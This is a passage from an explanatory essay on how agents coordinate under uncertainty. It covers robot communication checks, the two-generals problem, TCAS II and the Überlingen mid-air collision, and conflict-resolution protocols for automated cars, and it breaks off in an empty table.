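For the carts with the better sensor, setting ε to 0.3 makes the threshold 70%. "A first" passes, with 86% of the probability in step 2 and 100% in step 3, while "B first" fails, with 14% and 0%. If B's signal points to A, B sends nothing and both carts carry out "A first". If it points to B, B sends the signal. B now sends its signal in only 14% of encounters, whereas under the strict rule it had to send it every time.

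The robots still can't end up with different plans if the threshold is 50% or higher, because two joint actions can't both have more than half of the probability, so at most one can pass. Below 50%, two may pass, and the robots may each choose a different one without sending anything. Agreement is then no longer guaranteed, but the robots can calculate its probability.

A third version, R-VERIFYAC-SIMP, saves computing time by starting with only some of the possible observations. The robot uses these to calculate an upper and a lower bound on each joint action's total. It adds more observations until one joint action's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others.

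### Search and rescue in simulation

Kundu and colleagues tested these procedures on two simulated robots looking for victims in a disaster area. The area is a grid, and each cell either contains a victim or doesn't. A robot can sense only the cell it is in, and its reading is wrong 25% of the time. The reward increases as the robots become more certain where the victims are. At each of 200 time steps, both robots plan one move ahead. The simulation ran ten times from each of three initial beliefs.

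The table gives the range of averages over the three initial beliefs. The procedures that send data have "ENFORCE" in their names, and each uses the check with the matching name.

| Method | Messages | Steps with different joint actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 400 | 0% | 1.2–1.4 s |
| Share nothing | 0 | 86.5–90% | 1.2–1.3 s |
| ENFORCEAC | 238–250 | 0% | 13–18 s |
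| R-ENFORCEAC, ε = 0.3 | 215–237 | 0% | 16–23 s |
| R-ENFORCEAC, ε = 0.9 | 167–175 | 0–1% | 53–409 s |
| R-ENFORCEAC-SIMP, ε = 0.9 | 167–182 | 0–1% | 30–147 s |

ENFORCEAC cut the number of messages by about 40% without any disagreements. The paper's text puts the reduction at 40 to 60%, but the reported counts support only the lower figure. The robots went up to five steps without communicating. In the only run whose rewards the paper plots, they did somewhat worse than robots that shared everything and much better than robots that shared nothing.

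With ε at 0.9, a joint action needs only 10% of the probability to pass, yet the robots still agreed in about 99% of steps. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to how often they will disagree. The drawback is computing time, which rises steeply as the robots communicate less.

The comparison leaves out a simple alternative in which one robot plans for both and sends its choice at every step. This would take 200 messages, fewer than ENFORCEAC needs, and would guarantee agreement as long as the messages arrive. But the planning robot would have to plan without the other's observations.

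### Mapping a building with real camera data

In the simulation, an observation is a single yes or no. Camera images contain far more data, so Kundu and colleagues also tested R-ENFORCEAC on recordings from small wheeled robots with cameras and laser scanners. Two robots map an indoor space while working out their own positions in it. They compare several possible routes mainly by how certain they would be of their final positions, and they plan again after every move. A camera measurement can take infinitely many values, so the robots use random samples instead of checking every possibility.

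Each figure is an average over 30 runs.

| Method | Rounds of communication | Measurements sent | Planning sessions with different joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 24.0 | 448 | 0% |
| R-ENFORCEAC, ε = 0.2 | 15.5 | 367 | 24% |
| R-ENFORCEAC, ε = 0.75 | 14.3 | 349 | 25% |
| R-ENFORCEAC, ε = 0.9 | 13.8 | 342 | 31% |
| Share nothing | 0 | 0 | 38% |

These results are much weaker than those from the simulation. At the strictest setting, the robots sent 82% of the data and still chose different joint actions in about a quarter of the planning sessions. In the exact version of the check, ε = 0.2 would rule out disagreement. Sampling is a likely reason for the difference, because the guarantee requires both robots to get the same totals, and robots that estimate them from separate samples may not.

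R-ENFORCEAC also scored between the two extremes on the planning objective. But each robot calculates that score from its own belief, and a robot that has received more data is more certain of its position whether or not the robots agree. The higher score therefore doesn't show how much the robots gained from agreeing.

When observations are this large, robots could send something smaller. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, agents send each other the joint action they suggest. The receiver rules out every belief that would have led the sender to suggest something else. In the doorway, A could work out from the suggestion "B first" exactly which signal B had received. On several standard test problems, this method worked about as well as central planning, as long as the suggestions ruled out enough beliefs.

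### Agreeing on the wrong plan

Two robots can pass the check and still choose a joint action that they would reject if they combined their data. This happens to the carts with two 80% signals in the 10% of encounters where both signals point to B. Each cart knows of only one signal, so each still prefers "A first". Together, the two signals lower the chance that A's load is urgent to 36%, which makes "B first" worth 8.56 and "A first" worth 7.44. Over all encounters, the carts lose only 0.11 points on average by not comparing signals, but the loss could be larger in other problems.

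*Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025) gives an example with two robots looking for fires. Each has just found that its own cell almost certainly has no fire and knows little about the other's cell, so both choose the plan in which they swap places. Although they agree on the plan, it achieves little because each robot goes to a cell the other has just checked. Had they combined their observations, both would have gone to a third cell that neither had checked.

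In the proposed method, a robot considers each set of observations the other robot might hold and works out which joint action would be best given both robots' data. It selects the joint action that is most likely to be best, or communicates if none is likely enough. It then estimates how likely the other robot is to select the same one. In 75 simulated runs on a grid of sixteen cells, this method scored −7.45 when judged on all the data, where a score closer to zero is better. R-VERIFYAC scored −7.55, and robots that shared everything scored −7.44. The proposed method and R-VERIFYAC each used an eighth of the possible communication and left the robots with different joint actions in a quarter of the planning sessions. The improvement over R-VERIFYAC is small given the reported spread of about 0.4.

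### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs for VERIFYAC and ENFORCEAC cover two robots, and Kundu and colleagues leave larger teams to later work. Each robot must know how accurate the other's sensors are, which actions the other can take and which it has taken so far. The robots therefore have to report their moves to each other even when they share no observations, and the message counts above don't include these reports.

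The robots must also be able to exchange messages instantly and without errors. Kundu and colleagues tested what happens when they can't by blocking all messages in 30 of the 200 steps of the rescue simulation, without telling the robots in advance. Robots that normally shared everything then selected different joint actions in about 21 steps. Robots using ENFORCEAC did so in about 16, although this number varied a lot between runs. ENFORCEAC has a slight advantage here because it needed no message in some of the blocked steps.

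In this simulation, a blocked message doesn't arrive. With real robots, the sender also may not know whether its message got through. The relaxed check is especially vulnerable to this, because A takes B's silence to mean that B has no objection, even if B sent one that got lost.

### The coordinated attack problem

The classic version of this difficulty is the problem of two generals, which Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, trace to the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no initial plan and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* treats the generals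 as one team with identical payoffs, so they have the same problem as the robots.

General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it has arrived, so A won't attack until B confirms. B sends a confirmation but doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A then has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some procedure made the generals attack after a certain number of messages had arrived. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must always attack together, the other general has to attack even if it doesn't arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the same argument removes each earlier message until none are left. But without any messages, the generals have no plan to attack. So the only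 procedure that guarantees neither general attacks alone is one in which they never attack.

The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct procedure, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also prove that if messages can get lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels.

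The carts are slightly better off because they can have a default, such as "A first", that is common knowledge from the start. But if any message may get lost and their plans must always fit together, then by the same argument they have to use that default every time. Their private signals can then never influence the choice, even if they send them to each other.

VERIFYAC doesn't need new common knowledge when it passes, because both robots calculate the result from the common history. ENFORCEAC needs new common knowledge because each observation a robot sends has to become part of that history for both robots at once, so it depends on perfect, instant messages.

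Uncertainty about delays can prevent common knowledge even if every message arrives. In one of Halpern and Moses's examples, a message takes either no time or a fixed time, say one second. The sender has to wait one second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver doesn't know when the message left, so it has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further level of knowledge about the other's knowledge takes another second, so the message never becomes common knowledge. If the delay were always exactly one second, the message would become common knowledge after one second. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) derives the same result for two players whose watches may not be perfectly synchronised.

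### What designers settle for

Computers coordinate with each other all the time, so designers must be managing with something weaker than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe several weaker requirements. One requires only that the agents act within a short time of one another, which is possible if every message arrives within a known time limit. Another requires only that they all act eventually, which is possible if every message eventually arrives. A third requires each agent to act when its own clock shows an agreed time, so their actions are as closely synchronised as their clocks.

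None of this helps if messages can disappear altogether. Halpern and Moses show that it is then impossible to guarantee even that the second general will attack eventually. The generals can still have a high probability that if one attacks, the other will too, provided that messages are likely enough to arrive. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that it is often quite difficult to say how likely that is.

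A careful choice of default makes this uncertainty less important. In the original doorway example, the two carts are equally likely to have the urgent load, and both follow A's signal. If B takes silence to mean "A first" and waits, a lost message leaves the carts either following A's plan or both waiting, and following A's signal remains better than a fixed rule until about 26% of messages get lost. If B takes silence to mean "B first" and drives on, a lost message can cause a collision, and the advantage disappears once 2.2% of messages get lost.

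## Two aircraft on a collision course

When two airliners are on a collision course, equipment on board determines which should climb and which should descend. This equipment, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), is a last resort. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, but TCAS II works independently of them, so it can still help when a controller has made a mistake.

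In *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, says that engineers in the late 1950s and early 1960s tried collision-avoidance designs that needed no cooperation between aircraft. These proved impractical. One major problem was that the two aircraft's avoidance manoeuvres must be compatible, which requires a reliable radio link between them.

### How two units choose opposite directions

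A TCAS II unit sends queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which also answer air traffic control radar. It uses the replies to track each aircraft's distance, bearing and altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest.

Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the TCAS II unit issues a traffic advisory when 48 seconds are left, if the aircraft are also close in altitude or soon will be. The pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and look for the other aircraft, but they shouldn't manoeuvre yet. With 35 seconds left, the unit issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", but it never advises a turn.

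To choose a direction, the unit projects the other aircraft's path to the point of closest approach. It then calculates where its own aircraft would be if the pilot started to climb within five seconds, and where it would be if the pilot started to descend instead. It generally selects the direction that gives more vertical separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation (600 feet at these altitudes) without doing so.

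Before it makes this choice, the unit checks whether the other unit has already sent a message. If so, it chooses the opposite direction, with a narrow exception for some advisories that would make the aircraft cross altitudes. If not, it relies on its own calculation. Either way, it sends its choice to the other unit every second while the advisory lasts. This message restricts what the receiver can choose. For example, a message from a unit that has chosen to climb limits the other unit to downward advisories.

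In most encounters, one unit detects the threat slightly before the other and in effect decides for both. Occasionally both detect it at the same moment and choose the same direction. The unit with the higher Mode S address, a number unique to each transponder, then reverses its choice.

### One encounter, with and without the message

Suppose airliners A and B are flying straight towards each other at a combined speed of 720 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles per second. A is at 36,010 feet and B is at 36,008. Each aircraft's unit knows its own altitude to the foot but receives the other's rounded to the nearest 25 feet, which is 36,000 in both cases. Each unit therefore calculates that its own aircraft is higher and should climb. B has the higher address.

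| Seconds left | Distance (nautical miles) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 9.6 | Both units announce "traffic, traffic". |
| 35 | 7.0 | Both units detect a threat, choose "climb" and send each other a message that rules out climbing. |
| 34 | 6.8 | Both messages have arrived. B's unit has the higher address, so it switches to "descend". A's unit keeps "climb". |
| 29 | 5.8 | Both pilots have begun to manoeuvre. |
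| 16 | 3.2 | The aircraft are 600 feet apart in altitude, and the units tell the pilots to level off. |
| 0 | 0 | The aircraft pass each other more than 600 feet apart, and the units announce "clear of conflict". |

The encounter is invented and leaves out many special cases, but the thresholds are real. I assume the pilots respond in the way the FAA says the system is designed for, reaching a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

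Without the message, both units would keep advising their pilots to climb. If both pilots obeyed promptly and climbed at the same rate, the aircraft would still be two feet apart in altitude when they met. Each unit, by tracking the other aircraft, could detect that it was also climbing. But if both units then reversed their advisories in the same second, both aircraft would descend together, just as two carts can make the same move when each allows for the other.

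The units need the message when small differences in their data could lead them to different answers. They wouldn't need it if the aircraft were flying level, one 500 feet above the other, because both units would calculate that the higher one should climb and the lower one descend. The units repeat the message every second, so losing one delays agreement by only about a second, although no number of repetitions could make agreement certain.

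According to the safety studies that the FAA cites, TCAS II reduces the number of near collisions by more than 90%, even counting those it causes. This reduction depends on pilots following its instructions.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near the German town of Überlingen, on Lake Constance. The Boeing was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots on board. The Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. All 71 people died.

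The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the flights from the cockpit recordings, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS unit. The times below are in UTC and come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles. Both had TCAS II, version 7, and the same air traffic controller in Zurich was controlling them.

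| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | Both units announced "traffic, traffic". |
| 21:34:49 | 8.5 | The controller began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | The controller's message ended, and the Tupolev's pilot pushed the nose down. At the same moment, the Tupolev's unit issued "climb" and the Boeing's unit issued "descend". |
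| 21:34:59 | 6.5 | A pilot in the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS said to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's captain was starting to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | 5.7 | The controller repeated the instruction to the Tupolev. |
| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | The Boeing's unit issued "increase descent", and the captain complied. |
| 21:35:19 | 2.5 | The Boeing's crew reported "TCAS descent" by radio. The controller didn't hear it. |
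| 21:35:24 | 1.5 | The Tupolev's unit issued "increase climb". Both aircraft were still descending, less than 100 feet apart in altitude. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. |

The two TCAS units had coordinated their advisories so that one aircraft would climb and the other descend. The Boeing was about 25 to 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, and the BFU found that this difference determined which aircraft was to descend. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed their first advisories accurately.

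The BFU concludes that the controller's instruction to the Tupolev would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev stays level** | Collision | Tupolev passes above |
| **Tupolev climbs** | Tupolev passes above | Tupolev passes above (the TCAS units' plan) |
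| **Tupolev descends** | Tupolev passes below (the controller's plan) | Collision |

The table assumes that if both aircraft descend, they do so at about the same rate, as these did. The Boeing's crew and the Tupolev's crew each carried out their part of a good plan, but they were following different plans.

### A decision-maker outside the agreement

The protocol between the units worked, but it didn't include the controller. TCAS had no active link to show controllers its advisories, so the controller could learn about them only if a pilot reported them by radio.

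That report took 23 seconds. The Boeing's copilot had left his seat to use the lavatory just before the first warning, so the captain had to fly the manoeuvre alone. The controller was then talking to the Tupolev, which kept the radio frequency busy. When the Boeing's crew got through, both pilots spoke at once, and another aircraft was calling the controller on a second frequency.

The controller's radar didn't help much either, because its picture updated only every 12 seconds. It did not show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision. By then, the controller had told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, which was out of date and strengthened their belief that they should descend. The controller also told them the Boeing was ahead and to the right, when it was to the left.

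The Tupolev's pilot in command knew about both instructions but had only seconds to choose between them, and the aircraft was already descending. The BFU thinks the crew would probably have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The pilot kept descending without taking into account that the other aircraft had probably received the opposite advisory.

### Incomplete and contradictory rules

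A rule on which instruction took precedence would have helped the crew, but the documents the BFU examined differed on this. Several came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards.

| Document | Guidance in 2002 |
|---|---|
| ICAO procedures for pilots | Advisories assist pilots, who keep "full authority" to decide how to resolve the conflict. |
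| ICAO technical standards | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. |
| ICAO procedures for controllers | Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a "backup" to air traffic control, but pilots must follow its advisories except in an emergency. |
| Tupolev operations manual | Looking out for other aircraft and obeying the controller are the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS is an additional aid. Pilots must not manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. |
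| Leaflet by a group of European aviation authorities | If the controller and TCAS disagree, pilots should follow TCAS. |

The leaflet gave the clearest answer, but it was not legally binding on either aircraft. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller above TCAS but prohibited what the controller was asking for. The rule for controllers would have helped only if the controller had heard the Boeing's report.

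The Tupolev's pilots had taken a TCAS course but had never practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised this, but their exercises didn't include an advisory that contradicted a controller.

Russia also had a right-of-way rule for aircraft meeting at the same altitude. A pilot who saw the other aircraft on the left had to descend, and a pilot who saw it on the right had to climb. Since the Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing climbed, the reverse of the TCAS advisories. This was a third convention that would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it, though it didn't apply in German airspace, and the BFU considers that right-of-way rules had no practical significance in this accident.

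### Other causes

The BFU names the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory as the immediate causes. To preserve the required separation, the controller needed to issue the descent instruction by 21:33:49, a minute earlier than he did.

The report traces this delay mainly to the way the Zurich control centre was run. Only two controllers were on duty for the night, and one had gone to rest. Management had known about this practice for years and tolerated it. The remaining controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace from two workstations, on two radio frequencies, and was busy with a delayed Airbus approaching a nearby airport.

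Technicians were also working on the centre's systems, so the radar display no longer showed the visual alert that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. An audible alert sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room noticed it. The main telephone lines were off, and the backup system had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe had received an alert about the two aircraft at 21:33:24 and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

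These failures explain only why the conflict reached TCAS. TCAS then produced a workable solution, but the aircraft still collided. To explain the collision, the BFU points to the incomplete and contradictory rules, which it lists among the systemic causes.

### Giving the onboard advisory precedence

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after it. The only exception would be if following the advisory was too dangerous. ICAO's procedures now contain this rule. The FAA also tells US pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

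Any ranking would have prevented the Überlingen collision if both crews had applied it. If the controller had come first, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing would have stayed at its assigned altitude. But there are reasons to put the TCAS advisory first. It appears only when the controller's measures have not kept the aircraft safely apart, so a rule that favoured the controller would often favour someone who had just missed the problem. TCAS also gives the other crew a matching advisory, whereas a controller may have spoken to only one crew. And TCAS recalculates the time to closest approach every second, while the controller in Zurich had to wait 12 seconds for a new radar picture.

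The rule against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory is useful even if a pilot doesn't follow the advisory. If the Tupolev had merely stayed level, the Boeing would have passed below it.

The BFU also recommended that ICAO start developing an automatic link to show advisories to controllers. TCAS units from version 7.0 onwards can broadcast advisories to ground receivers. If the ground equipment receives and displays an advisory, the controller can avoid contradicting it.

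### Reversing an advisory

The precedence rule still depends on pilots following it, so engineers also changed what the units do when a pilot moves the wrong way. Version 7 could already reverse an advisory during an encounter between two aircraft with TCAS. According to the BFU, it did so only if all of these conditions were met:

- The opposite direction had to promise more separation than the original one, and more than 100 feet.
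- The aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in altitude in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds had to be left before the calculated collision.

The conditions were meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. At Überlingen, the aircraft descended so close together that the conditions were never met. The Boeing's unit issued "increase descent" instead. The Tupolev had begun to descend first and was by then slightly lower, so when the Boeing's crew complied, they descended towards it and the difference in altitude shrank.

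Version 7.1, whose technical standard was approved in 2008, detects this kind of vertical chase and can reverse the advisories sooner. The FAA attributes the change to Überlingen and a 2001 near collision in Japan in which a pilot also manoeuvred opposite to an advisory.

A reversal creates a new coordination problem, because two units reversing independently could again select the same direction. The units therefore use their addresses once more, and the one with the lower address can reverse its advisory and signal the other, which then reverses too. They can make only one such reversal per encounter.

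At Überlingen, the Tupolev had the lower address. A reversal would have changed its advisory to "descend", which its crew was already doing, and the Boeing's to "climb". Eurocontrol simulated the accident with a modification of this kind, which engineers had developed before the collision. The BFU reports that the simulated units reversed their advisories, and that the aircraft would have had enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed the new one. Coordination could then still have worked after one crew departed from the agreement, as long as the other crew kept to it.

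Version 7.1 also changed the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" to "level off, level off". Pilots who heard the old wording were supposed to climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite.

### The successor system, ACAS X

Engineers have since developed a family of systems called ACAS X. TCAS II relies on handwritten rules, whereas ACAS X looks up its advisories in tables computed in advance from a model of how aircraft are likely to move. Two aircraft still have to choose compatible manoeuvres, however. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, coordinates in the same way as TCAS II, so an aircraft with ACAS Xa can coordinate manoeuvres with one that has TCAS II.

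ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, can also advise turns. This gives two drones more ways to avoid each other, but also more combinations of maneuvers to coordinate. When a drone meets an airliner that has TCAS II, the two can coordinate only on climbing and descending, because TCAS II doesn't advise turns.

ACAS X is available in the United States, but as of mid-2026 airliners did not have to carry it. NBAA (2024), a business aviation association, reported that the FAA's revised guidance covered the operation of both TCAS and ACAS. The Air Current reported that, after a midair collision near Washington in January 2025, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended for the first time that the FAA make ACAS X mandatory. The NTSB wants it installed in new aircraft of the types that must now have TCAS and retrofitted in existing ones.

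In April 2026, the House of Representatives passed the *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026*. The bill would require civil helicopters flying in the controlled airspace around the busiest airports to have ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters (summary by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026). But the technical standard for ACAS Xr was still unpublished in June, according to the aviation news service AIN (2026).

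### Why this conflict is relatively easy to settle

For two aircraft, the basic choice is between climbing and descending, and often either aircraft could safely be the one to climb. The units therefore don't need to find the best plan, as long as they choose the same plan. The FAA warns that with three or more aircraft, a unit may be unable to find an advisory that gives the intended separation from all the others.

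The crews also share the goal of avoiding a collision. Neither gains by insisting on climbing, so they have no reason to bargain or to misreport their altitude. Regulators can require airlines to install equipment that follows one tested protocol, with a unique address for every aircraft.

Even under these favourable conditions, the system took decades to introduce. Work on it began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Congress made it compulsory only after another collision, over Cerritos in California in 1986. US airlines had until the end of 1993 to install it in all their larger passenger aircraft.

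## Two cars that both want the same lane

TCAS can tell either aircraft to climb because the crews don't mind which one does, but drivers who need the same stretch of road usually care who gives way, since that driver loses time. Damm and colleagues developed a procedure for automated cars with this conflict. In their example, car A is heading towards an obstacle in its lane on a two-lane highway, and car B is approaching fast from behind in the left lane. The cars can exchange messages by radio.

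Suppose car A wants to change lanes immediately without slowing down, and car B wants to keep its speed. With complete information, they are in conflict if each could reach all its goals with the other's help, but they couldn't both do so together. A, however, has only its sensor data and whatever B tells it.

### What A considers possible

A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, indicates that B is slow. A can't tell which sensor is right, so B is fast in some of A's possible worlds and slow in others. Each world is an account of the past and the possible future that fits some consistent part of A's evidence. Anything A's sensors can't detect can vary freely between worlds.

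A strategy specifies what a car does at each moment, based on what it believes has happened so far. A winning strategy for a set of goals achieves them in every world that A considers possible. It can still fail, because the real situation may not be among those worlds.

A car may be unable to achieve all its goals, so each combination of goals has a weight, a number that expresses how much it is worth. The longer version of this work, *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), gives A the goals of avoiding collisions, changing lane soon, going ahead of B if B is slow, and letting B pass first if B is fast. All four together have a weight of 6. Smaller combinations have lower weights, and any combination without collision avoidance has a weight of zero.

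| A's strategy | If B is fast | If B is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Change lane ahead of B | A should have waited | A reaches all its goals |
| Change lane after B has passed | A reaches all its goals | A should have gone first |

Neither strategy wins, because each fails in some of A's possible worlds. The contradictory readings would not matter if A's only goal were a slow, comfortable drive without a collision, because A could stay in its lane and wait for B to pass, which works at either speed.

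### When A believes there is a conflict

The outcome also depends on what B decides to do. A therefore begins with joint strategies, which specify the behaviour of both cars, and selects those that would achieve its best attainable set of goals if B cooperated. A then considers what B might do instead, assuming that B will pursue its own goals without trying to help or hinder A. If none of A's strategies works with every strategy B might reasonably choose, A believes that it is in conflict with B.

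Let (a, b′) be a joint strategy that achieves A's best set of goals, where a is A's part and b′ is the part A would like B to play. Let (a′, b) be a joint strategy that achieves B's best set of goals in one of A's possible worlds. A believes it is in conflict if, for every such (a, b′), there is some (a′, b) for which the combination (a, b) is miscoordinated and fails to achieve both sets of goals.

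Under this definition, whether A sees a conflict depends on B's options as well as its intentions. Suppose A and B are driving side by side and each wants only to avoid a collision. A has no reason to expect B to swerve into it, so it sees no conflict. But if a broken-down car blocks B's lane and B has no way to avoid a collision, A can no longer predict B's behaviour from B's goals. A then has to allow for anything B might do, so it believes there is a conflict.

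### Sharing observations, plans and goals

The procedure has four levels, and A moves to the next one only if it still has no winning strategy. Damm and colleagues vary the example slightly so that there is a problem to solve at each level.

At the first level, the cars share observations. B tells A that it is fast. A gives this report priority over its own sensors and rules out every possible world in which B is slow. Changing lane after B has passed is now a winning strategy. B has disclosed only its speed, which A was already trying to measure, and can still drive as it likes.

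Now suppose B is far enough away that it could brake hard before reaching A. If B did brake, A would rather go first. A can't decide from B's current speed alone, because it still considers worlds in which B slows down later. At the second level, A asks about B's plans, and B replies that it won't decelerate. A then rules out the worlds in which B decelerates, and waiting becomes a winning strategy. B has revealed part of its plan, and it has less freedom because A is now relying on it not to brake.

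B may prefer to keep its plans private. At the third level, A instead discloses its own goals and asks B to respect them. A wants B to stay fast so that A can change lanes soon after B passes. If B adopts this goal, A can again rule out the worlds in which B slows down. This time A gives up some privacy, and B can no longer slow down for its own reasons.

### Deciding which goals to give up

At the first three levels, the cars find a way to achieve all their goals. That is impossible if A wants to drive fast and change lanes immediately while B also wants to drive fast. A may know everything about B's speed, plans and goals and still have no winning strategy in the worlds it still considers possible.

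At the fourth level, the cars therefore drop goals instead of possible worlds. They consider each combination of A's and B's goals for which a joint strategy exists and choose the one with the greatest weight. A function W assigns a whole-number weight to every combination of the two cars' goals.

In the example, avoiding a collision has the greatest weight, and B's goals come before A's because B is in the fast lane. The final settlement achieves both cars' goal of avoiding a collision and B's goal of staying fast. A waits, giving up its goals of driving fast and changing lane immediately. B gives up none of its goals, but neither car can now depart from the joint strategy.

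### Tracing a belief to its source

To drop the right worlds, A has to know what evidence they are based on. Damm and colleagues label each piece of information with its source, as in "radar: B is fast" and "lidar: B is slow". A source can be a sensor, a rule of the road or even one of the car's goals. A must either accept everything from a source or reject all of it.

A structure called a justification graph combines these sources into groups, none of which may contain a contradiction. If A's camera shows that B is in the left lane, the camera can share one group with the radar and another with the lidar, but the radar and the lidar can't share a group. Each group describes its own set of possible worlds. A single list of everything A's sensors report would be useless because any conclusion follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so A could prove both that changing lane was safe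 and that it wasn't.

When B reports that it is fast, A can see that the report supports the radar reading and contradicts the lidar reading. A then rejects the lidar reading and keeps the worlds based on the radar. The labels would also help an investigator find out later why A waited. Damm and colleagues consider such explanations necessary for the public to accept automated cars.

### Finding the cause of a conflict

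Damm and colleagues use Yices to look for conflicts. Yices is a logic solver that determines whether a set of statements can all be true at once. The statements describe where the cars are at each time step, how they can move and which strategies they follow. To test a strategy, the program adds the statement that A misses one of its goals. If all the statements can still be true together, the strategy can fail. Otherwise, it always succeeds in the worlds being examined.

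The solver can also help to find out why a strategy fails. Suppose A is so close in front of B that the first four of these statements can't all be true:

1. A changes lane now.
2. B keeps its speed.
3. Radar: B is fast.
4. A and B don't collide.
5. Rain sensor: the road is dry.

The first four form a minimal unsatisfiable core, meaning they contradict each other but any three are compatible. The fifth plays no part in the contradiction, so the cars can look for a solution among the first four. They can check the radar reading at the first level, discuss whether B will keep its speed at the second or third, and reconsider A's immediate lane change at the fourth.

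This list is invented, but the full procedure follows the same logic. It tests each of A's strategies against the strategies B might choose and records the causes of every failure. If no strategy passes, the procedure tries to remove these causes, starting at the first level, and repeats the tests whenever A obtains new information. If A still has no winning strategy after the fourth level, the procedure ends without a resolution, and the cars need an outside arbiter.

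### What the case study covers

Damm and colleagues tried the procedure on variations of what they call a toy example. Two cars on a two-lane highway hop from one position to the next, and each can change lane or choose its speed. The tests illustrate that a solver can find such conflicts. But Damm and colleagues report no running times or success rates and don't compare the procedure with a simpler rule, such as always giving priority to the car in the fast lane.

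The procedure also assumes that A's view of its surroundings doesn't change while it decides. At 120 km/h a car covers 33 metres every second, so a real car would need a time limit, which Damm and colleagues leave to later work. They also leave out the case in which A and B ask about each other's plans and neither can answer until the other has. The two lazy robots on the grid had a similar problem, with each waiting for the other to move.

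### Other cars, false reports and mistaken beliefs

The definition of conflict covers only two cars. A treats every car except B as part of its surroundings, although it can choose to negotiate with one of them instead of B. Separate agreements between pairs of cars could clash. For example, B might promise A that it will keep its speed and then find that a third car needs it to brake.

The procedure also relies on truthful reports, and B may have a reason to lie. If B is slow, A would like to move into the lane ahead of it. By claiming to be fast, B can make A wait and keep the lane clear for itself. A's record of sources doesn't protect A, because the false report matches the radar reading, so A would reject the correct lidar reading.

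A may also misjudge what B believes. It assumes that B's picture matches one of A's own possible worlds, whereas the robots that checked whether they needed a message considered what each might have observed. Damm and colleagues note that their definition leaves out, for example, a case where A thinks there may be an obstacle on the road but believes that B thinks there isn't. This could easily happen on their highway. B would then see no reason for A to leave its lane and might not expect it to.

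### Two cars with different rankings

The fourth level depends entirely on the function W, which Damm and colleagues assume exists. They say only that W will have to reflect morals, ethics and the law. Cars from different makers may each have their own version of it.

Suppose both makers put collision avoidance first but weigh the other goals differently. One maker's software counts every goal once. By that count, A should go first, because letting A in achieves two of A's goals, driving fast and changing lane immediately, while letting B pass achieves only one of B's. The other maker's software counts the goals of the car in the fast lane three times, so B should go first by three to two.

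| | B counts fast-lane goals three times | B counts every goal once |
|---|---|---|
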